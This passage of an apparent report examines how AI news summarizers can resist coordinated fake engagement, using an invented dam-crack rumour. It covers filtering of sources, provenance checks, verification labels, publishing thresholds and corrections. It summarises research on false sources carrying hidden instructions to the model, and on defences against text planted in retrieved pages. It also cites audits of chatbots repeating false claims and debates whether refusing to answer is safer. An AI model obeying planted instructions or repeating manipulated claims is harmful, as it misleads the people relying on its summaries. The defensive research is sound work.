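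The researchers tested the method on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs. For each question, the summarizer received four accurate sources, one accurate but very short source, and two false ones, one of which also contained hidden instructions to the model. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

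| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all the sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Model told to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Sources filtered by score | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These are large gains, but a language model wrote the sources, and most of them were accurate. In a test of just 43 questions with real web pages, some of which the researchers had altered, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%. In that test, deceptive sources scored 0.047 on average, barely below the weakest group of truthful ones at 0.049.

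The method can also filter out short sources, even accurate ones. In the main tests, the short but accurate source averaged 0.039 on one set of questions and 0.053 on the other, both below the cutoff of 0.06. A source that addresses few claims has few chances to agree with other sources. A water company's first denial may be a single sentence, so the filter could remove the most important source.

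Filtering cost about seven cents a question. The researchers suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build reputations for sources.

They also tested one form of collusion by adding four sources that contradicted every claim, enough to outnumber the truthful ones. The method still produced the right answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for majority-based scoring. But these four sources only contradicted claims. The researchers didn't test a group that agreed on one false story, as the 400 accounts would.

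A large enough group of this kind would probably defeat the scoring rule. Suppose five of seven sources tell the same false story about the dam and two tell the truth. Suppose also that the two groups give opposite answers about every claim, and that yes and no are equally common. Two sources on the same side score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against each other, and two on opposite sides score 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Averaged over the six other sources, each colluder gets 0.17 and each truthful source gets −0.33, so the filter would keep the false story and discard the true one.

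The mathematical guarantees assume that sources don't copy one another. Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources say one thing and an eleventh contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the eleventh. They suggest removing near-duplicates first and giving more weight to sources with good reputations. An operator would therefore still need clusters and ratings alongside this method.

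### Leaving out what users write

Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler defence against the planted text. They blocked eight sites with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from the searches of one agent, Co-STORM. This stops the attack on those sites, but it also reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages.

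The researchers conclude that blocking harms the reports, but the harm they measured was small. An automatic grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers point out that the grader mostly measures how well the model writes and that neither number fully reflects the loss of first-hand experience. This objection is reasonable, especially for breaking news. A report on antivirus software can draw on many other sources, but in the first minutes after a dam cracks, posts may be the only source. Instead of blocking posts, a news summarizer could use them to prompt a search for other evidence, but not to confirm a claim by themselves.

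Lighter filters did not reliably catch the planted text. The researchers tested three detectors that look for unusual or unnatural wording, and these scored between 0.615 and 0.675, where guessing scores 0.5. The planted text was also more fluent than what real users had written, so a filter that removed odd wording would have removed the genuine posts first. Checking the finished report worked no better, because a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled one another.

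A language model could screen the retrieved text instead. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33–61%. They give no figure for how much screening would catch.

When operators rely on another company's search, their share of user-generated content may change without warning. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* reports measurements by Promptwatch, a company that tracks which sources AI systems cite. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026, but 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. Reddit citations also fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode.

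The cause of Reddit's fall is unknown. Promptwatch suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data collection. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches that targeted a particular site jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, but Search Engine Journal notes that the timing doesn't fully match the fall. Willison (2026), a software developer, looked for evidence that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none, though OpenAI keeps those instructions secret. Lawfare mentions another abrupt shift in September 2025.

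None of this shows that OpenAI was reacting to manipulation. A fall in citations also doesn't prove that ChatGPT stopped using Reddit, because a model can use a page without citing it. An operator that depends on such a search service should record the mix of sources behind its summaries daily and repeat its manipulation tests whenever that mix changes sharply.

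## Checking where posts, accounts and media came from

After discounting a post's likes, an operator still has to judge the post itself, partly by where it came from. Provenance here means three separate things: who made a file, who runs an account, and where a claim first appeared. An operator who establishes one of these still knows little about the others. For example, a video may be real or fake whether an anonymous account or a resident using a real name shared it.

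| Question | Usual evidence | What a good answer establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made this file? | A signed record attached to an image or video | Which device or program produced it, and perhaps when | Whether it shows what the caption claims |
| Who runs this account? | Identity checks, location labels, proof of personhood | A name, a country or the existence of a person, depending on the check | Whether that person saw anything |
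| Where did this claim first appear? | Credits, links, copied wording, posting times | How many separate origins the claim has | Whether any of them was right |

### Signed records for images and video

The main technical standard for files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It calls its signed records Content Credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator creates one in five steps, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out in far more detail:

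1. It writes down facts about the file, such as the device, the edits or the use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that comes out differently if even one pixel changes.
3. It combines the facts with the hash and signs them with a secret key.
4. It can get a signed timestamp from an outside service.
5. It attaches the result, called a manifest, to the file.

Anyone can then check the file with software that recomputes its hash and compares the result with the signed hash. The software also checks who signed the record and whether that signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA (2025) keeps a separate list for timestamp services.

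The hash makes the record hard to forge, but it no longer matches if a platform shrinks the photo on upload. Platforms may also remove the record, and a screenshot is a new file that never had one. In a set of slides, C2PA (2024) outlined a partial remedy called a "soft binding", such as a watermark or a visual fingerprint, which survives moderate changes and lets software find the lost record. A fingerprint only matches approximately, so it is weaker evidence than the hash.

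*SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an analysis that found a gap in how the checking software handles trusted timestamps. An attacker could use the gap to cast doubt on a genuine record. The software handles withdrawn keys even less well. Both problems matter for breaking news, where the main dispute is often over a photo's date.

Support for the standard is patchy. Leica and Sony have sold cameras that can sign photos, Google's Pixel 10 phones sign them too, and Adobe and OpenAI attach credentials to images from their generators. Most phones in a crowd beside a dam will not sign photos, and a signed photo may lose its record on the way to the summarizer. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many news images still carry a valid record by the time anyone sees them. An operator can test the platforms it uses by posting a signed photo to each one, fetching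 it the way its summarizer would, and checking how much of the record is left. Until most genuine photos arrive with records, a missing record is not evidence that a photo is fake.

A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether what it depicts is true. A camera will sign a photo of a screen showing a fake. It will also sign a real photo of harmless damp on a dam wall, which someone can then caption as a crack. The signature doesn't normally identify the photographer either. C2PA removed personal and organisational identity from its core standard, so anyone who wants to name a person or company adds a separate signed statement. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, the specification for these statements, treats them as a trust signal independent of the signature from the camera or software.

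The separation is useful for a witness in danger. C2PA guidance also allows someone to remove particular facts from a record, which could include the location, as long as the new record shows that something was removed.

In the first half hour, a signed record is probably most useful for ruling things out. If the photo of the "cracked" dam carries a valid timestamp from three years ago, it can't show a crack that opened this morning. But the record can't help detect fake popularity. Likes and votes are stored in the platform's database, not in the file, so adding 400 fake likes to a signed photo doesn't change the file or invalidate its signature.

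### What X's blue checkmark means now

Twitter started verifying accounts in 2009, after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued over a fake page in his name. For more than 13 years, a blue checkmark meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (Jackson and Szóka, 2026) recounts how Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and began selling the checkmark to subscribers, with hardly any change in how it looked. According to X's help page, the checkmark now means that the account has a paid subscription and meets the eligibility rules, but it doesn't mean that X has checked anyone's ID.

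On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of this was for the checkmark. The rest was for X's poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data. According to the evidence summarized in Fabbri (2026), *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing an application, and users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the checkmark meant.

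X gives subscribers' replies more prominence than other people's, with a bigger boost for more expensive subscriptions. It doesn't seem to be public whether Grok, when summarizing a thread, receives the replies in the order users see them. If it does, someone could buy a better position in what the model reads by paying for a checkmark, much as they could by buying likes.

X submitted remedies in March 2026 and now calls these users "premium" instead of "verified" in Europe, while telling them that it is ["business as usual"]. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that a new label isn't enough and that X should change how its algorithm treats the checkmark. They are right where summarizers are concerned, because the label's wording doesn't affect how software ranks replies.

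The case is still open. X asked the EU's General Court in February to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The action plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) covers the advertising archive and researchers' access, but not the checkmark. X has until about January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside audit follows. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient.

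Whatever the court decides, an operator should not treat the checkmark as evidence of identity. A fee makes 400 accounts more expensive to run, but the Tel Aviv headline of 2024 seems to have started with accounts that paid it.

### Country labels

In November 2025, X began showing where each account is based. Axios (2025) reported that, according to the investigator Benjamin Strick, several accounts posing as American women who supported Donald Trump were in Thailand. An Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers turned out to be in Nigeria and was suspended within days. DiResta, in *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos*, called the feature useful.

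It was also wrong about some people. Fortune (2025) found that it showed the American author Hank Green as based in Japan. It placed three NBC journalists in locations they had recently visited. The most serious error concerned a man posting from Gaza. His label showed that he had connected through the British App Store, and the Israeli government included his account among those it called fake. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he answered with a video filmed in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, to take a master's degree in London.

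X's head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted to errors in the company's location data, especially for some old accounts, and promised 99.99% accuracy after an update, a figure nobody outside X can check. Even if it is right on average, errors will be more common among accounts that use a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise their location. Both covert operators and people hiding from their own government have reason to use one.

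Labels are therefore more useful for judging groups of accounts than single accounts. Suppose all 400 accounts in the dam rumour claim to live in the city, and X shows 350 of them on another continent. Travel and faulty data could explain a few of those, but not 350. If one account with a foreign label posts a photo of water coming through the wall, the label is a poor reason to ignore the photo, because the owner may be a student home for the holidays.

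A country label also can't show that someone is near the dam, and a more exact label would be dangerous. X lets users in countries that punish speech show only a region, such as South Asia, according to another Fortune (2025) article. A summarizer that gave less weight to accounts using this option would penalise the people who need it.

### Proof of personhood

Some researchers want to replace guesses about accounts with cryptographic proof that a person is behind each one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed credentials that let people show online services that they are human without revealing personal information. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), an issuer checks that someone is a real person, the user keeps the credential, and a service such as a social network asks for proof. The proof can be "zero-knowledge", meaning that the service learns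 only that the user holds a valid credential. Some schemes rely on government documents, and at least one uses an iris scan.

If each person could get only one credential, and a platform accepted each credential for only one account, the operator behind the dam rumour would need 400 people instead of 400 accounts. That would be a real obstacle, but it wouldn't have stopped the volunteers in India who pasted prepared tweets, since they were all real people. People could also rent out their credentials or let software post for them. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that bots and humans lie on a spectrum, which a yes-or-no credential can't capture.

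The risk to anonymous witnesses depends on who issues the credential. With a well-designed proof, the platform doesn't learn who they are, but the issuer has met them, and in some countries the issuer would be the government they are exposing. Other witnesses have no documents or refuse an iris scan. A news summarizer should therefore count a credential in an account's favour when estimating how many people are discussing a story, but never require one from somebody reporting what they saw.

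### From 30 articles to one post

Two hours into the dam rumour, a summarizer finds 30 articles saying that the dam has cracked. An auditor opens each one and asks where it got the information:

| Articles | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| 17 | Word-for-word copies of a story on a regional news site |
| 7 | Rewritten versions that credit the regional site |
| 3 | A screenshot of a post, with no other source |
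| 2 | An AI summary, which had cited the regional site |
| 1 | The regional site itself, which quotes "a resident" |

The resident cited by the regional site wrote a post at 2:02 p.m., and the screenshots show later posts that repeat its wording. All 30 articles trace back to this one source, who may not be a real person.

Suppose the odds of a crack on any given day are 1 to 1,000, and a post like this is 20 times as likely to appear if the dam has cracked as if it hasn't. One post raises the odds to 20 to 1,000, or a probability of about 2%. A second witness who noticed the crack independently would multiply the odds by 20 again, raising the probability to 29%, and a third would raise it to 89%. Thirty articles that copied the first post would leave the probability at about 2%, but a summarizer that counted them as 30 independent witnesses would put it at nearly 100%. These numbers are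 invented, but other numbers would also show a gap between copies and independent witnesses.

An article counts separately if its reporter added new reporting. If one of the seven rewriters had phoned the water company or sent a photographer, that article would have a second origin for part of its content. The auditor therefore needs to trace each claim rather than each article. The cluster counts used to weight sources should also include each origin only once.

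Anyone outside the platform can usually identify only the earliest post they can find, which may not be the first. Its author could have copied it from a private chat, or someone could have deleted earlier posts, as the Turkish operators did within minutes of posting.

### How well software does the tracing

Parts of this work are already automatic. *Infini-News* (2026) makes 1.3 billion news articles searchable by exact phrase and keeps the duplicates, so a researcher can look up which outlet first published a quotation. A search would quickly find the 17 word-for-word copies but miss a rewritten version that shares no long phrase with the original. The archive covers news sites, so it also wouldn't contain the post from 2:02 p.m.

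Matching by meaning catches rewritten versions but introduces a new kind of error. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarizer that extracts claims from each document, groups the ones that match, and links every sentence it writes to a source passage. One failure the paper lists is merging claims that aren't equivalent. For example, the summarizer might group "The dam has cracked" with "engineers are monitoring a crack in the dam", and a calm official notice would then appear to confirm the rumour. The link takes a reader to the right passage but doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

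*Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested software on a related task, tracing numbers in papers written by AI research agents to their sources. A simple check that looked for the same number in the source accepted 87% to 95% of the claims it should have rejected. A stricter checker that also compared the context around the number approved 85 of 211 claims, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. However, comparing context kept only about 60% of the traceable claims. News would probably be harder to check, since rumours often contain no number to look for. Where there is a number, context still matters, because if two articles both mention "12 metres", one may mean the length of a crack and the other the depth of the water.

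A language model given the same pages may not notice that they share an origin. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested this with documented cases of circular reporting, in which a claim spreads from page to page until the copies look like confirmation. One was the story that the children's book character Amelia Bedelia originated in Cameroon. The table shows how many of ten such claims each model accepted as established.

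| What the model saw | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Pages repeating the claim | 7 | 1 |
| The same pages plus one on the claim's provenance | 1 | 0 |
| The same pages plus the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim began | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, GPT-4o-mini was given the original page and treated it as one more source that agreed. A weaker model evidently needs to be told that the other pages come from this one, so an operator should give it the tracing result, such as "30 articles, one origin", instead of a longer list of links. Claude Opus did much better, but there were only ten cases, and models sometimes rejected a claim because its published debunking was in their training data, which won't help with a rumour that is two hours old.

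Published fact-checks are also harder to combine than they should be. *SoK* notes that the format fact-checkers use to share verdicts doesn't require a common identifier for each claim, so software can't reliably tell when two organisations have reached different verdicts on the same claim.

### When the crowd is fake and the post is real

Provenance is most valuable when fake engagement has gathered around a genuine post. Suppose a resident photographs water coming through the dam wall. The phone signs the photo, the account has posted about the neighbourhood for six years, and the search for an earlier version of the claim finds nothing. Then 400 coordinated accounts like and share the post. The people running them may be advertising their services, as the Turkish operators did, or trying to make the water company's critics look dishonest.

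A system that suppressed every post with suspicious likes would hide this one, and anyone who wanted to hide a true report could buy fake likes for it. An operator that has checked the file, the account and the claim separately can disregard the 400 likes and keep the photo. The operator then has one apparently genuine witness, whose photo shows water on a wall but not why it is there. The next step is to look for a second witness who was standing somewhere else.

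## Deciding when to publish, what to say and how to correct it

After grouping the accounts, weighting the sources and tracing the claim, an operator often still doesn't know whether the claim is true. The operator can publish the story normally, or publish a short notice of what is established, with no push notification and an early expiry time. It can also hold the story and search again every few minutes, or show no summary and leave readers with ordinary links.

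### Weighing a false alarm against silence

The harm that a false story would do and the harm of delaying a true one determine how much evidence the operator needs. For the dam, suppose the costs are as follows, in invented units:

| Choice | Cost if the dam is sound | Cost if it has cracked |
|---|---|---|
| State the crack as fact | 30 | 0 |
| Publish with limits | 1 | 20 |
| Wait or show nothing | 0 | 100 |

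If p is the probability that the dam has cracked, each choice has an expected cost:

expected cost = (1 − p) × cost if sound + p × cost if cracked

A limited notice is expected to do less harm than silence once p, the probability of a crack, passes 1.2%. Stating the crack as fact is expected to do less harm than a limited notice once p passes 59%. In the earlier example of counting witnesses, one independent witness put p at about 2%, two at 29% and three at 89%. One credible witness would therefore justify a limited notice, and three would justify a plain statement. The 400 accounts justify neither, because their posts are not evidence of a crack if their operator would have posted the same thing about a sound dam. In that case, p stays at about 0.1%, and silence is expected to do the least harm.

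Different costs would move these thresholds. If a false alarm cost only 5, the formula would favour stating the crack as fact at 17%, when the statement would probably be false. Urgency can justify an early notice, but it doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. The operator should therefore also set a minimum standard of evidence for anything it states as fact, as in this rule:

| Harm if false | Harm of delay | Independent sources | Signs of coordination | Decision |
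|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Two or more | No | Publish, naming the sources |
| Low | Low | One at most | Yes | No summary |
| High | Low | One | Yes or no | Wait (for example, an accusation against a named teacher) |
| High | High | None outside one linked group | Yes | Wait, alert a person, and search again every few minutes |
| High | High | One or two | Yes or no | Publish with limits |
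| High | High | Three, or confirmation from a source with direct knowledge | Yes or no | Publish at once |

Signs of coordination lower a story's source count but never block the story by themselves, because many are false alarms and true reports can also attract fake engagement.

Google says it holds back AI Overviews on "rapidly evolving" topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The share rose to 32.1% on the day the Artemis II Moon mission launched. Phrasing also made a large difference. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of questions and for 70 of the 87 queries that began with "has". A resident who types "has the dam cracked" is using a form of query that often produces an Overview. Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it would hold back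 an Overview in this case.

### The dam at 5, 30 and 120 minutes

A trending list shows a story to people who never asked about it, whereas someone who asks about the dam has already heard the rumour. Answering that person spreads the rumour very little, and refusing leaves them with nothing but the posts. The operator should therefore decide separately for each:

| Time and true state of the dam | What the operator has found | Trending list | Answer to a direct question |
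|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, sound or cracked | 400 linked accounts, no separate witness, no official statement | Nothing yet | No official warning or independent report found; link to the official warnings page |
| 30 minutes, sound | The water company's denial | Nothing | The company says the dam is sound, and no independent report contradicts it |
| 30 minutes, cracked | The same denial, plus a resident's photo that passes the provenance checks | A limited notice with the photo's source, the denial and the warnings page | The same |
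| 120 minutes, sound | An inspection report, and 30 articles that trace back to one post | The inspectors' finding, if the rumour has spread widely | The inspectors found no crack |
| 120 minutes, cracked | An evacuation order from the fire brigade | The order, with its area and time | The same |

If the dam has cracked, leaving the story off the trending list at five minutes is a mistake, but nobody can know that yet. The operator can shorten the mistake by phoning the water company, checking river gauges and looking for photos taken from the other bank. The times are only examples. If the fire brigade orders an evacuation after eight minutes, the order should appear then.

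At 30 minutes, the operator shouldn't let the denial cancel the photo, because the company may have a reason to play down a crack.

### Is refusing safer?

A chatbot could avoid these problems by declining to answer. The best-known figures on that choice come from NewsGuard, which tested ten leading chatbots with false news claims. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) links the rise in false information to live web searches, which chatbots adopted as they stopped declining to answer.

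| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

The last row follows from the other two and agrees with NewsGuard's (2025) press release, in which the combined failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Headlines about the doubling of false answers left out this improvement. Per 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones than before. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the chatbots did slightly better when they refused more, but they did better by answering if a correct answer does at least 1.25 times as much good as a false one does harm.

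Even that comparison favours refusal, because every prompt concerned a false claim. Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* explains that NewsGuard put each of ten claims in a neutral prompt, a leading one and a malicious one designed to evade safeguards. A chatbot that refused to discuss a real crack in a dam would not lose marks in this test. Axios noted that answering more prompts and searching the web had also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard itself said refusing had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

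The figures also don't show that refusals turned into false answers. Perplexity debunked every claim in 2024, with no refusals, yet it repeated false claims in 47% of its answers a year later. Both the claims and the models had changed by then.

The results vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that failures, including refusals, fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. The August audit put them at 35%. NewsGuard suggested that July had less breaking news, while in June events had moved faster than the fact-checks that chatbots rely on. It also thought the chatbots were treating a claim's frequent repetition as a sign of consensus.

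Later audits found lower rates. Chatbots repeated false claims "more than 28%" of the time in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), and when NewsGuard tested ten Western chatbots on pro-China claims in August 2026, they failed 24% of the time. These audits used different claims, so they don't prove steady improvement, but they show that chatbots can answer more questions without the rate staying at 35%.

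Noticing when a question assumes something false is a more useful skill than refusing to answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on same-day BBC stories. The best answered about 94% to 96% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added one false detail to the question, the accuracy of four leading models fell to between 19% and 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. "Why did the dam crack?" is therefore a riskier question than "Has the dam cracked?" An operator should also check the final answer, because a model can notice a problem and still answer incorrectly.

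### Three ways to word the rumour

| Wording | What it asserts | What 400 accounts can do |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam has cracked" | Something about the dam | Make it look true |
| "Posts claim the dam has cracked" | Something about posts | Make it true by posting |
| "Reports of a crack are trending but unconfirmed" | Something about posts and their popularity | Make it true by posting enough |

The third wording helps the people behind the rumour the most, although it looks the most careful. It is accurate even when the trend is fake, and readers who had never heard of the rumour learn that a crowd is discussing it. Some of them will search for the dam or post about it, which adds real activity to the trend.

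Readers may also trust a summary more if it seems popular. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed some of their 4,927 US participants AI answers with the percentage of users who had supposedly found them helpful. They picked the percentages at random, either between 65% and 95% or between 5% and 35%, so the figures were unrelated to the answers' quality. Participants still trusted answers with the high figures more.

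A summary of an unconfirmed story should leave out how popular the story is and report what someone has established, such as "The water company says the dam is sound. No evacuation order was in force at 2:35 p.m." If the popularity is itself the news, as with an organised campaign, the summary should include it and identify the organisers.

### Do readers notice caveats?

Words like "allegedly" may do little to change how people judge the person described. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) taught 32 people in Germany about strangers, for example that one had bullied an apprentice. Some claims were stated plainly as fact, and others were presented as gossip with phrases like "allegedly" or "people say". Participants came to dislike the strangers about equally either way. A separate group rated the gossip as somewhat less trustworthy than the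 plain statements (5.7 versus 6.7 on an 11-point scale), so people can notice the qualifier without changing their opinion of the person.

Naming the source may not help much either. In *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, negative headlines lowered readers' opinions of the people in them whether or not readers trusted the source. An explicit "disputed" tag worked better in *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, where participants no longer clearly trusted people from positive headlines more than people from negative ones. A separate label may be harder to overlook than one word in a sentence. But these experiments all measured opinions of people, and readers may treat a claim about a dam differently.

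Marking uncertainty would slow the dam rumour, but it would also slow a real warning. Li and Aral found that highlighting the passages an AI was unsure of made people trust the answer less and want to share it less. Links increased trust even when they were broken or invented, so a link to one of the 400 posts could make the rumour more convincing. An operator also can't count on caveats to calm people down. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes inconsistent effects on readers' emotions in studies of cancer news.

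Moving a doubtful summary down the page is a weak safeguard. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about subjects such as raw milk. One-sided AI summaries moved people's attitudes towards the side the summaries presented, although they added no information to the results below. The effect on attitudes was stronger at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no clear difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

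Nobody seems to have tested where a caveat should go in an AI news summary, though the first sentence is the sensible place. Morgan Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none but doubted that it helps much after a reader has scrolled through several repetitions of the false claim.

### Keeping what the model read

To correct a summary properly, the operator has to know what the model received, and the live web is a poor record of that. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and checked each one against the pages cited. They found that 11.0%, or about one in nine, lacked support:

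| Problem | Share of all claims |
|---|---|
| No cited page mentioned the claim | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagreed with one another | 1.4% |

The true rate may be lower. The researchers couldn't read cited posts on social networks. If those posts supported every doubtful claim they might have covered, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers also fetched pages after a delay, often of hours or days, and some had changed by then. Only 48% of claims in the climate category matched their sources, mainly because weather pages update constantly.

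Since a faithful summary of a false rumour would pass this test, the operator needs enough information to investigate the sources as well as the writing. It should save for each summary:

- the text the model received, in order, with each post's ID and time;
- the likes, replies and views at that moment, and any minimum number of likes the search required;
- the model version, source ratings and clusters;
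- every version of the summary, where and when it appeared, and who approved it.

With this record, the operator can run the summarizer again with the fake likes set to zero and see whether they made a difference.

### Withdrawing the summary and reaching its readers

A corrected summary doesn't reach readers while servers keep sending out stored copies of the old one. If 2,000 people a minute read the false version and the copies last 15 minutes, another 30,000 people will see it after the correction. Limiting copies of unconfirmed stories to one minute would reduce that to 2,000. The operator also has to withdraw copies from its apps and from companies that republish its summaries.

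After the test by NPR and NewsGuard, the queries Microsoft had failed no longer produced AI summaries, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. DuckDuckGo asks users to flag bad answers and says it fixes them continuously. Fixing individual queries is quick, but a differently worded question may bring the false claim back. Blocking websites has a similar weakness. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. An operator should link the correction to the claim itself, so that it applies to every wording and every site.

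Publishing a fact-check elsewhere may not be enough to correct a model's answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several AI models before and after it wrote about the claims. An operator should therefore give its model the correction directly, then ask about the dam in several ways to see whether the correction worked.

Newspapers usually add a dated note to a corrected article, but only people who reopen the article see it. Someone who read a false summary saying that a dam had cracked may already be driving away. The operator should send them the correction the same way it sent the summary, starting with the true information: "The dam is sound, according to inspectors. Our 2:20 p.m. summary wrongly said it had cracked." It should alert only people who were shown the false version, because alerting everyone would spread the rumour to many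 who had missed it. If the operator doesn't know who read the summary, it can put the correction where the summary appeared. Less urgent errors, such as those in celebrity gossip, rarely need an alert.

The false summary can also become a source for the next one, so the operator should exclude its own summaries from retrieval and give no weight to articles that got the claim from them. If the summary had a public page, the operator should replace the text with the correction instead of deleting the page, because deleting it would remove the explanation of what went wrong. The operator should then ask search engines to fetch the page again, since they may still hold the old text. A "noindex" tag would keep the page, including the correction, out of Google's results and AI Overviews, so it is better suited to summaries that are still unconfirmed.
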